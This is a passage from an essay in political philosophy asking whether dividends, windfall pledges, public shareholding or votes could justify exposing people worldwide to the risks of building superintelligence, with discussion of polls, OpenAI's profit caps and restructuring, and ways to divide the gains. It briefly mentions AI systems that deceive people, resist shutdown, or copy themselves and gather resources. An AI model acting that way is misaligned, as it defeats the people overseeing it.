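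In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons explains this by distinguishing between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. You accept a benefit if you try to get it, or if you take it willingly and knowingly. If you can't easily avoid the benefit, you accept it only if you also think it is worth what you have to give in return. Simmons contrasts Nozick's listener with a man who refuses to help dig a neighbourhood well and then sneaks out at night to fetch water. The man has accepted the benefit, so he owes his neighbours his share of the work.

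Someone who signs up for ChatGPT is more like the man at the well, because she looked for the benefit and took it. She should follow the terms of service and pay if she agreed to pay. The man owes his neighbours some digging, but his drink of water doesn't give them permission to store explosives under his house. Similarly, by using today's chatbot, she hasn't agreed to the dangers of a superintelligence that the company wants to build with her subscription money.

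A dividend is even weaker evidence of agreement. If a fund paid money into the girl's account automatically, she would receive it without choosing to. If she spent it, she would be accepting it knowingly, but returning it wouldn't make her any safer, so keeping it would show only that she would rather face the danger with the money than without it.

The political philosopher George Klosko has a good reply to Simmons. He thinks people can owe a share of the costs of benefits they never accepted, if everyone needs the benefits and the costs are fair. His main example is national defence, and a cure for a deadly disease might qualify too. But a duty to help pay for something indispensable doesn't seem to include a duty to let its producer endanger you.

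Nozick also asked whether we may violate people's rights as long as we fully compensate them. He objected mainly that the violator would keep all the gains above the victim's loss, and that everyone would live in fear, including people who were never harmed. He was more willing to allow such violations when getting consent beforehand was impossible or very expensive, provided they didn't cause general fear.

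Sharing the benefits answers the objection about who keeps the gains, but not the objection about fear. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Because of this fear, Nozick's exception doesn't fit AI well, even though asking for everyone's consent beforehand would be impractical.

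### If the results are good, do people need a say?

Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a right to a vote for its own sake. A vote gives people some power over others, so he thinks they should have it only if the arrangement leads to morally better results. On this view, a developer who kept everyone safe and shared the gains fairly would already have given people what a vote is supposed to secure.

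But the instrumental view helps developers only if people do better without a say. A developer's owners would get much of the profit from a faster launch but bear only a tiny part of the total risk, so they have a reason to be reckless. People who expected little profit from the launch would have a stronger reason to check the safety tests. A developer also can't prove in advance that a gamble with everyone's life will turn out well. Someone who cares only about results could therefore want the public to be able to stop a launch.

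In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that good treatment isn't enough to make someone free. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but the master could change his mind, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, where nobody can interfere in your life at their own discretion. A developer is like the kind master if it pays the girl well but can raise her risk next year without answering to her.

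Pettit's view avoids the veto problem because it doesn't require everyone to agree. A government can tax you without your consent and still not dominate you, if citizens share control of it equally and can challenge its decisions in elections and courts. The girl's mother couldn't stop AI on her own, but she would have as much control over it as anyone else.

Critics such as Thomas Simpson object that nobody could ever be free by Pettit's standard, because a large enough group of your fellow citizens could always unite against you. They may be right that perfect non-domination is impossible, but people could still be freer when the public can stop a developer than when the developer answers to nobody.

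### What pollsters have asked

There has been no binding vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence, but several American polls have asked about it. One of the most detailed, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It defined *superhuman AI* for respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It also told them that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to be rapid, perhaps taking only months or weeks. This last point may have made some of them more cautious.

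*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents survey results from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% wanted it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

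Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes, as well as people who were unsure or gave answers that the pollsters called ambiguous.

Later polls asked different questions. The 2026 figures below come from the Quinnipiac poll, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a second Bryson Gillette survey that Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, and a Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported.

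| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards; 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | 82% yes |
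| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | What should companies developing powerful AI do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Should Congress pause advanced AI until rules exist, and ban superintelligence? | More than two-thirds yes |

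Most Americans in these polls want proof that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it, but many would accept it once they had that proof. The share who want a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. Only 21% chose a ban when the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory standards instead, but 63% preferred a temporary ban when the only other choice was no regulation. Data for Progress asked about a bill aimed at systems that could resist being shut down, and few people would want such systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

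In the 2025 poll, about two-thirds of respondents thought that creating abundance and eliminating scarcity was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but 64% still wanted nobody to build it, or nobody to build it until it was safe. Many people must therefore have seen abundance as a good reason without thinking it justified building superhuman AI before it was safe. But abundance in general isn't a personal payment, so the poll can't show how many people a dividend would persuade.

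It also casts doubt on the claim that better-informed people would agree. Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it was safe, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. But the quiz included questions about whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score partly measures how much someone has heard about the dangers. People who called themselves experts were more willing to involve the companies in decisions.

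#### Citizens' assemblies

Someone who answers a pollster may have thought about superintelligence for less than a minute. A citizens' assembly could give a more considered answer, because its randomly chosen members hear from experts and debate before they decide. In November 2025, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland met in such an assembly and produced 20 proposals on AI, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). No citizens' assembly appears to have decided whether anyone should build superintelligence.

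Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five ways to involve citizens from around the world, including a review of AI summits and scientific reports. If organisers chose 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 40 would be American and one would probably be from Azerbaijan. Those chosen could explain what people want after hearing the arguments, but it would still be up to governments to act on their conclusions.

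### Whose vote counts?

Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. America's midterm elections in November 2026 probably came closer to this than earlier ones. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. But few Americans thought either party would handle AI better, so it would have been hard for voters to express a view on superintelligence by choosing between them.

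Even a perfect American referendum would leave out 96% of the people exposed to the risk. If 60% of Americans voted to build superintelligence, they would be accepting the danger for the girl as well as for themselves. In Pettit's terms, American voters would control the developer, but she would remain subject to their power.

Some democratic theorists think everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin takes this so far that nearly everyone in the world might get a vote on nearly everything. That seems unworkable, because a change in American interest rates affects people everywhere and would therefore require a worldwide vote. But someone can reject such a vote and still think people should have a say before another country risks killing them.

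A worldwide vote would be very hard to run fairly. Many people live under governments that wouldn't let them vote freely. If each country had one vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly, Azerbaijan would count as much as India, which has over 100 times as many people. The girl is too young to vote, so an adult would have to represent her. And if 51% of humanity voted yes, nearly 4 billion people would face the danger even though they, or someone representing them, had voted no.

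The voters could require much more than a bare majority. This would give opponents a lot of power, but a no vote is easier to correct than a yes vote, which nobody could reverse if it led to extinction. After a no vote, people could vote again in five years if safety research went well, although some would die while waiting for cures.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify how much support would be enough or which public has to give it. Sharing the benefits might increase public support, but it wouldn't satisfy the safety condition.

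### Would voting shares give people a say?

In an article published by DT Next, Sanders says he wants his fund to give the public votes as well as money. The federal government would hold half of each company's stock and have equal representation on its board, so it could block decisions that hurt Americans. This would give the public much more power than a dividend would, and more than Altman's 5% stakes, which would usually be too small to block anything. The board seats would matter because even half the stock might not carry half the votes. The founders of some technology companies hold shares with extra votes.

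But the government would cast these votes, and citizens could influence it mainly through ordinary elections. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he worries about China, according to the Los Angeles Times. The same article reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 67% disapprove of how Trump handles AI. If his administration controlled the fund's shares, it could use them to make companies move faster, against the wishes of the people who were supposed to own the shares.

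One solution would be to let Americans elect the fund's trustees. Another would be to require the fund to vote against any launch that failed an independent safety test. But a law could impose the same test on every developer, including those the public owned no part of. It would also protect people without giving them a financial reason to hope the launch went ahead.

Sanders writes that "the American people" must decide the future of AI. His fund would give Americans a share and some control, but the girl would get neither. If the fund instead belonged equally to everyone alive and its owners elected the trustees, she or her guardian would have a small part in the decision. Of the proposals to share AI's benefits, this would come closest to consent, but only because it gave people votes, which they could have without the money.

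### Why should AI need a vote?

Developers might reply that nobody voted on whether to introduce electricity, cars or the internet. That is mostly true, but voters have decided on some technologies. In 1978 Austrians narrowly refused to let a finished nuclear power plant open, and in 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Since so many useful inventions spread without a referendum, anyone arguing for a vote on AI has to show how its dangers are unusual.

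If cars had turned out much worse than expected, any country could have banned them. In practice, governments learned from accidents and made cars safer. Superintelligence could cause a disaster that nobody survives to learn from, and no country could protect its citizens just by keeping the technology out. These are good reasons to ask people before building it.

The closest precedent is probably the first nuclear test. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the danger and judged it very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in secret in July 1945, without asking the public. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources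 on its own, added that more research was needed, and released the model.

Neither decision led to deaths in a global catastrophe. But people can still complain about being exposed to a serious risk that did them no harm, as in Suikkanen's example of Russian roulette.

The need for a vote still depends on the size of the risk. Häggström says he wouldn't object if the driver tried a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing them, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. A developer who could show its system was that safe wouldn't need a worldwide vote on the danger or owe anyone a dividend for the risk.

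## Can a promise that nobody can enforce justify a risk taken today?

No developer can yet show that a superintelligence would be anything like that safe. In return for the risk, developers mostly offer people a share of future gains. People are exposed as soon as somebody runs a dangerous system. The money would come years later, if at all, and the developer would largely control whether it came.

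Suppose the baker lights her wood-fired oven today and pins up a notice promising the residents a tenth of her profits once the oven has paid for itself. If she tears the notice down after a year, the residents will have lived with a year of fire risk that can't be undone and received nothing for it.

### What doubt does to the price

Suppose a guaranteed payment of $3,000 would just make up for the risk to the girl in Azerbaijan. If there is only a 30% chance that the developer will pay, a promise of $3,000 has an expected value of $900. The developer would have to promise $10,000 to give her an expected value of $3,000.

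Modest doubts about each step can reduce the chance of payment to 30%. Suppose the developer has a 70% chance of earning the profits it promised to share, a 70% chance of still having to honour its promise if it does, and a 60% chance of then paying in full. The girl would have a 29% chance of getting her money, even if there is no catastrophe.

Promising three times as much may not be enough, because extra money is worth less to people the more they have. On Jones's figures for an average American with a risk aversion of 2, a guaranteed 46% rise in consumption would offset a 5% risk of death. If the chance of receiving the rise is only 30%, no amount is large enough, because even unlimited wealth would offset a risk of less than 5%, compared with 14% if it were guaranteed.

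O'Keefe and colleagues expect the Windfall Clause to earn a company goodwill. That goodwill would start on the day the company signs, long before it owes much, so the company could benefit for years and never pay the public anything. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that signing might make a company feel freer to behave unethically elsewhere, or give it political cover for doing so.

### Does a pledge to everyone give anyone a claim?

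When you promise a friend something, she can insist on it or release you from it. The girl has never heard of OpenAI's charter, so she hasn't accepted its promise of "broadly distributed benefits" and can't release the company from it. On Scanlon's account of promising, we owe it to people to do what we deliberately led them to expect, if they wanted that assurance, but no developer has led her to expect anything.

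Other people can more plausibly say that the promise was made to them. Some employees may have taken jobs, and some donors may have given money, because of a developer's mission. A government may have held off regulating a company that promised to share its profits. If they relied on the promise, the developer wrongs them by breaking it, even though the promised benefits were meant for others.

The girl's best argument is that she bears the risk, whether or not she heard the promise. If Bostrom and colleagues are right that fairness therefore entitles her to a share, the developer owes her something even if it pledged nothing, and the pledge only helps to settle how much. A developer that uses its pledge to defend the risk also can't consistently say later that the pledge was a voluntary gift. But both arguments are moral, and she couldn't take either to court.

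A voluntary offer can be worth little to the people it is meant for. Union Minière, a Belgian company, made huge profits from Congolese uranium while the atomic bomb was being developed. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare in the colony. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the governor declined it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no right to the money, so they couldn't object to his decision.

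### Would the Windfall Clause bind a company?

O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the clause. A company would sign it with a distributor, the body that hands out the money. If the distributor promised something in return, such as publicising the company's generosity, the clause would be an ordinary contract.

Even a promise to make a pure gift could be binding under *promissory estoppel*, a doctrine that lets courts enforce a promise if the promisor should have expected others to rely on it, they did, and breaking it would be unjust. According to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a pledge to a charity can be binding without proof that anyone relied on it. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and his estate owes the rest. California and New York require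 someone to have acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor would meet this requirement.

Shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the clause, and a later payment wouldn't restart that period. In a Delaware case, shareholders sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract their company had signed to charter ships, and the court ruled that carrying out an old contract wasn't a new wrong. A shareholder's challenge to a windfall payment made 20 years after the signing would therefore probably fail.

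A well-drafted clause could also block some obvious ways to avoid paying. It could count the profits of a company's subsidiaries, so the company would gain nothing by moving money between them. The company couldn't legally pay the profits out to shareholders first, because dividends have to come from what is left after its debts. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help much either, because the sale price would count as profit.

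#### Who could sue

The distributor could sue a company that refused to pay, but the girl probably couldn't unless the contract gave her that right. If the distributor were the proposed Windfall Trust, she would be one of its beneficiaries and could hold its trustees to their legal duties. If the distributor were a charity, usually only a state attorney general could sue its managers for misusing the money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an independent outsider, called a "contract plaintiff", the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

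So the clause could be legally enforceable. Enforcing it in practice would be harder, because any company that owed a large payment would, by definition, be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might outspend the distributor in court, find a loophole, or bribe or threaten judges. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would be an advantage in the lawsuit. But a company that was already breaking the clause might not hand over that AI. Enforcement against such a powerful company seems to be the clause's weakest point, and in a shorter paper O'Keefe and colleagues say they don't offer the clause as a "bullet-proof solution".

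### How OpenAI's profit caps ended

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. When it created a for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If someone invested $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. OpenAI (2019) expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees, so the nonprofit stood to receive nearly everything if the company succeeded on that scale.

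The public had little control over these caps. OpenAI negotiated them with each investor, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different ones. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would grow to more than 600 times within ten years.

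In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company.

Replacing the caps with a 26% stake is better for the Foundation, and so for the public, if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if it makes the enormous profits that the caps were designed to share. Suppose that under the caps, investors and employees would have taken the first $1 trillion of the company's value. If the company ended up worth $500 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps, whereas its stake would be worth $130 billion. If the company ended up worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, whereas its stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, leaving aside any extra shares it earns. The actual total of the caps isn't public,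 but the pattern would be the same for any figure.

#### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI couldn't set all the terms of this change itself because it was a Delaware charity operating in California. It had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit in that plan as a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

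Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for over a year and hired an independent financial adviser to help check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Mondaq lists the commitments she secured:

- The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
- The company puts public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.
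- The nonprofit keeps its access to OpenAI's research and technology.
- OpenAI tells the attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the nonprofit's safety committee can also stop a product's release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate agreement with OpenAI on behalf of the state's people (California Attorney General, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025) and decided not to oppose the restructuring in court.

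These conditions are much better than a mission statement because two public officials can enforce them. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told the Inquirer the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Only two of the nonprofit's directors have to be people who don't sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to find them. The conditions mainly concern safety and control. They don't entitle anyone in Azerbaijan to a payment, and the officials who can enforce them answer to Delaware and California.

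#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission and enriched themselves. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted a court order undoing the for-profit structure and $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. For a claim to be on time, the harm had to have occurred after a cutoff date, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, as International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

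OpenAI's lawyers had also argued that no binding agreement required it to remain purely a nonprofit, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). The jury never had to decide whether that was true, and Michigan Public (2026) notes that the verdict did not address whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. The case therefore shows neither that OpenAI kept its promises nor that courts won't enforce promises like these.

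Musk's suit against OpenAI shows how hard such promises are to enforce. He was a founder with written evidence, a direct grievance and almost unlimited money for lawyers, but he lost because he sued too late, and the jury never reached his main complaint. He also runs a competing AI company, which gave OpenAI a reason to call the suit an attempt at sabotage. The deadline for suing, which would protect a Windfall Clause from shareholder lawsuits, here blocked an attempt to hold a company to its mission. Someone who waits to see whether a developer will keep its word may miss it.

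### What happened to other voluntary commitments

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This position is coherent, since a pause by one developer may only let a less careful one get ahead. But competition was the main reason to want the promise, because a developer with no rivals would find it much easier to stop.

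In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The government and the companies settled on this voluntary arrangement even after months of serious incidents. It is too early to tell whether the companies will keep to it.

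Developers sometimes stop without being required to, as OpenAI did when it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Voluntary restraint therefore has some value, but the people exposed to the risk depend on the company to decide when it starts and ends.

Promises to share money may last longer than promises to pause. A developer that pauses loses its lead immediately, while one that promises a share of future profits gives up little until it has won. But investors consider future profits when they decide whether to invest, and OpenAI removed its caps on investor returns while it was still raising huge sums, years before the caps were likely to produce a windfall for the public.

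### When would rivals sign and keep a Windfall Clause?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that competition could also give companies a reason to sign. It starts from an earlier model of an AI race, in which each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster occurs.

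How much safety the winner chooses depends on two numbers. One is Δ, its lead in capability over the runner-up. The other is *enmity*, e, which measures how bad it is for a company to see a rival win, compared with a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety is:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The leader knows this risk is terrible but would lose the race by being more careful.

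Now suppose every company pledges a share τ of the winner's prize to good causes. Losing becomes less painful, because the rival keeps less and the companies care somewhat about the causes. Let d be how bad they think it is for the money to go to those causes, again compared with a disaster. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), which makes the race less fierce. Here are the results if d is 0.2:

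| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Value of the race to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 |
| 65.2% | 100% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

The winner does best by pledging about two-thirds of its prize, because it will probably live to enjoy what is left and probably wouldn't if it kept more.

To get everyone to join, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company risks being the only one to give its winnings away. They also find that the pledge becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. In a typical race between two companies, with about a 23% chance of disaster, both would pledge the whole prize if d were at most about 0.4.

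They also find that a company usually wouldn't try to leave after learning who was ahead, because even the leader would still prefer the clause to a dangerous race without one, although it might want to pledge less. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already take full safety precautions, because then it only loses money under the clause. In the example, a company with a lead of 0.5 gets 1 without the clause and 0.8 if it has pledged everything. The company most certain of its windfall would therefore have the most reason to break its promise.

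In this model, a credible pledge makes the people exposed to the risk safer before any money is paid, a benefit found in no other argument for unpaid promises. But the pledge works only if the companies believe it. If they think there is a 30% chance that the winner will honour the 65.2% pledge, safety rises from 40% to only 48%.

Several of the assumptions are also generous. At d = 0.2, companies value money given to good causes at 80% of money they keep, which few investors would. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every company equally and that one refusal stops the clause from taking effect. Bova and colleagues count only the companies' payoffs, so a deal that is good for every company could still leave the girl with too much risk and too little money.

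### Ways to secure the promise

A developer that wants people to count on its promise can give up some of its power to break it. The main ways of doing this leave people with different things to rely on:

| Device | What people have before any windfall | Who could still let them down |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The developer's word | The developer |
| Payment in advance | Money | Nobody, once they have it |
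| Shares held in trust | Part of the company | The trustees, or a company that dilutes the shares |
| Statutory levy | A law that applies to every developer in the country | A later legislature |
| Bond | A deposit or an insurer's guarantee | A regulator that sets the bond too low |

*Payment in advance* is the safest device here for the recipient, and the only one that helps someone who later dies in a catastrophe. Gyeongju, which was due its main payment early in construction, is still demanding the annual fees that were supposed to follow. The San would also have done better with a fixed sum than with royalties on a *Hoodia* product that never reached the market. But a developer can't pay out a windfall it hasn't earned, so early payments will usually be much smaller.

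*Shares held in trust* avoid part of that problem, because the company hands over a claim on its future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a variation in which a nonprofit holds bonds that it can convert into shares only if the company earns a windfall. They would also let the company sell new shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the nonprofit's, which would make it easier to raise money but would put new investors ahead of the public.

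A *statutory levy* is harder to escape than a pledge and doesn't disadvantage generous developers against their domestic rivals. But collecting the money reliably doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. American nuclear utilities paid a fee on their electricity for about three decades to finance a permanent waste repository. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars, and the country still has no repository for that waste.

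*Bonds* come from industries that leave damage behind. Before an American company opens a surface coal mine, it must post a bond large enough for the government to restore the land if the company doesn't. The company gets its money back in stages as it does the work. The public usually has to chase a company to keep such a promise, but here the company has to act to recover its money. The system fails when regulators relax it, as some states did by letting large coal companies guarantee their own bonds. Several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

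An AI developer could put shares in escrow, with instructions to transfer them to a global trust if it missed a promised payment. It could also agree to forfeit them if it launched a system that had failed an independent safety test. The second condition would be especially useful because it would penalise the developer before a catastrophe instead of afterwards, when there might be nobody to collect. But forfeited shares could never fully compensate for human extinction, so the arrangement could only discourage recklessness.

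### Should a promise be able to change?

Developers can reply that they would be foolish to fix their commitments now, when nobody knows what AI will cost, who will lead or what governments will do. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", although it said its commitment to the mission was permanent. In court, its lawyers argued that building advanced AI took far more money than a nonprofit could raise. If the caps had driven investors away, the company might never have made a profit, and the nonprofit's right to most of its profits would have been worthless.

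This is a good reply to anyone who wants promises that can never change. Bova and colleagues' model also gives it some support. In the model, companies that know their positions can often make the race fully safe with a smaller pledge than they would have needed earlier.

But a promise can be flexible without letting the company that made it decide when to change it. The Windfall Clause adjusts to economic growth because it measures a company's profits as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that if a government later taxed the windfall, an independent body could decide whether the tax should replace the company's payment. OpenAI's restructuring was subject to outside control. The company needed two attorneys general not to oppose it, and the nonprofit kept an oversight role that it would have lost under the first plan.

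The people exposed to the risk had no such official acting for them. If a developer keeps the right to revise what it pays them, it should expect them to discount the promise, and it can't count the full amount when it argues that the risk is worth taking.

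## How should the gains be divided among the people exposed?

Even a promise that everyone could rely on wouldn't settle how much each person should get. Suppose a fund has $9,000 a year to divide among three people exposed to AI's risks:

- A healthy *student* of 20 lives in a rich country, spends $40,000 a year and can expect to live another 68 years.
- A *pensioner* of 75, a retired journalist, lives in the same country and also spends $40,000 a year, but can expect only another 12 years.
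- A *farmer* of 30 lives in Nigeria, speaks Yoruba, spends $1,000 a year and can expect another 40 years. No developer has trained a model on anything she wrote.

At least four rules for dividing the money are plausible, and each goes with a different reason for sharing it.

### Four ways to divide $9,000

The simplest rule is *equality*. Each of the three has one life to lose, and no one's life counts for more than anyone else's, so each gets $3,000. Bostrom and colleagues add a self-interested reason to spread the gains widely. Nobody can be sure who will build advanced AI or where, and an extra dollar means less to people the richer they are, so it makes sense for people to agree in advance to share the winnings, as if they were buying insurance. This argument was probably stronger when the paper came out, because shareholders of today's leading developers have a good idea whether they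 would gain or lose from such an agreement.

A rule of *need* gives the money to whoever would benefit most from it. An extra $3,000 would quadruple the farmer's spending but raise the student's by only 7.5%. With logarithmic utility, the farmer would benefit about 19 times as much. Even with all $9,000, she would still be much poorer than the other two, so this rule gives her everything. Bostrom uses the example of a hundred-dollar bill to separate two reasons for favouring a poor person. She may get more out of the money, and she may have a stronger claim to it because her life is going worse. The second reason would apply even if a rich person had run out of cash, needed a taxi home and would benefit just as much from the bill.

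A rule of *exposure* pays people according to the danger they face. If the danger is a sudden catastrophe that could kill everyone this year, all three have the same chance of dying and each gets $3,000. But the student would lose 68 years of life, the farmer 40 and the pensioner 12. If the fund pays by years at risk, it pays $75 for each year, so the student gets $5,100, the farmer $3,000 and the pensioner $900. The shares also depend on when the catastrophe would happen. If it were 20 years away, the pensioner would probably be dead already, the student would have 48 years at risk and the farmer would have 20.

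A rule of *contribution* pays people for what they gave to the technology. Suppose developers trained their models on the pensioner's articles and on half as much text from the student's online posts. The pensioner gets $6,000, the student $3,000 and the farmer nothing.

| Rule | Student | Pensioner | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Need | $0 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Exposure, by chance of death this year | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
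| Exposure, by years of life at risk | $5,100 | $900 | $3,000 |
| Contribution | $3,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

The farmer gets at least a third of the money under every rule except contribution. The pensioner gets his largest share under contribution, a small share if the fund counts years, and nothing under need.

If a developer owes people money because it endangered them, it should divide the money according to their exposure. Equal shares then seem fairer than shares based on years at risk. At $75 a year, a 30-year-old in the student's country would get $4,350, while the farmer, also 30, would get $3,000. The fund would pay her less because she was born in a country with worse hospitals. Paying each person the smallest sum they would accept for the risk would be worse still. The farmer would probably accept far less than the student, because a little money makes a bigger difference to her.

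People's chances of dying could also differ. An engineered pandemic might kill more people where hospitals are poor, while a collapse of the power grid might be worse for people in cities than for people who grow their own food. Nobody knows enough about these dangers to adjust each person's share for their risk, which is another reason to start with equal shares.

But not all of the money has to be payment for the risk. A fund could divide half of the $9,000 equally and the rest by need, giving the farmer $6,000 and the other two $1,500 each. Everyone would get something for being endangered, and most of the money would still go to the person it would help most.

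### Equal money, unequal prospects

Even if each of the three gets $3,000, they have very different reasons to welcome or fear superintelligence. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from an early launch and the most to gain. His break-even figures don't show these differences because they are averages for everyone alive.

Suppose a launch has a 30% chance of killing everyone at once. If it succeeds, people live 20 years longer than they otherwise would have.

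| Person | Years left without a launch | Expected years with one | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 68 | 61.6 | −6.4 |
| Pensioner | 12 | 22.4 | +10.4 |
| Farmer, if she gets the treatment | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Farmer, if she doesn't | 40 | 28 | −12 |

The launch is a good bet for the pensioner and a bad one for the student, and an equal dividend does little to change that. If safety work would make the launch much less dangerous in 15 years, the student could wait for the better odds, but the pensioner would probably be dead by then.

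Many people think policy should give extra weight to whoever is worst off, a view philosophers call *prioritarianism*. Since the old, the sick and the poor gain the most from launching early, Bostrom concludes that prioritarians should want superintelligence sooner than his other models recommend. He considers the objection that people in poor countries might have more years to lose because their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap is much smaller when he compares the years people of all ages have left, but people in rich countries still have more left on average.

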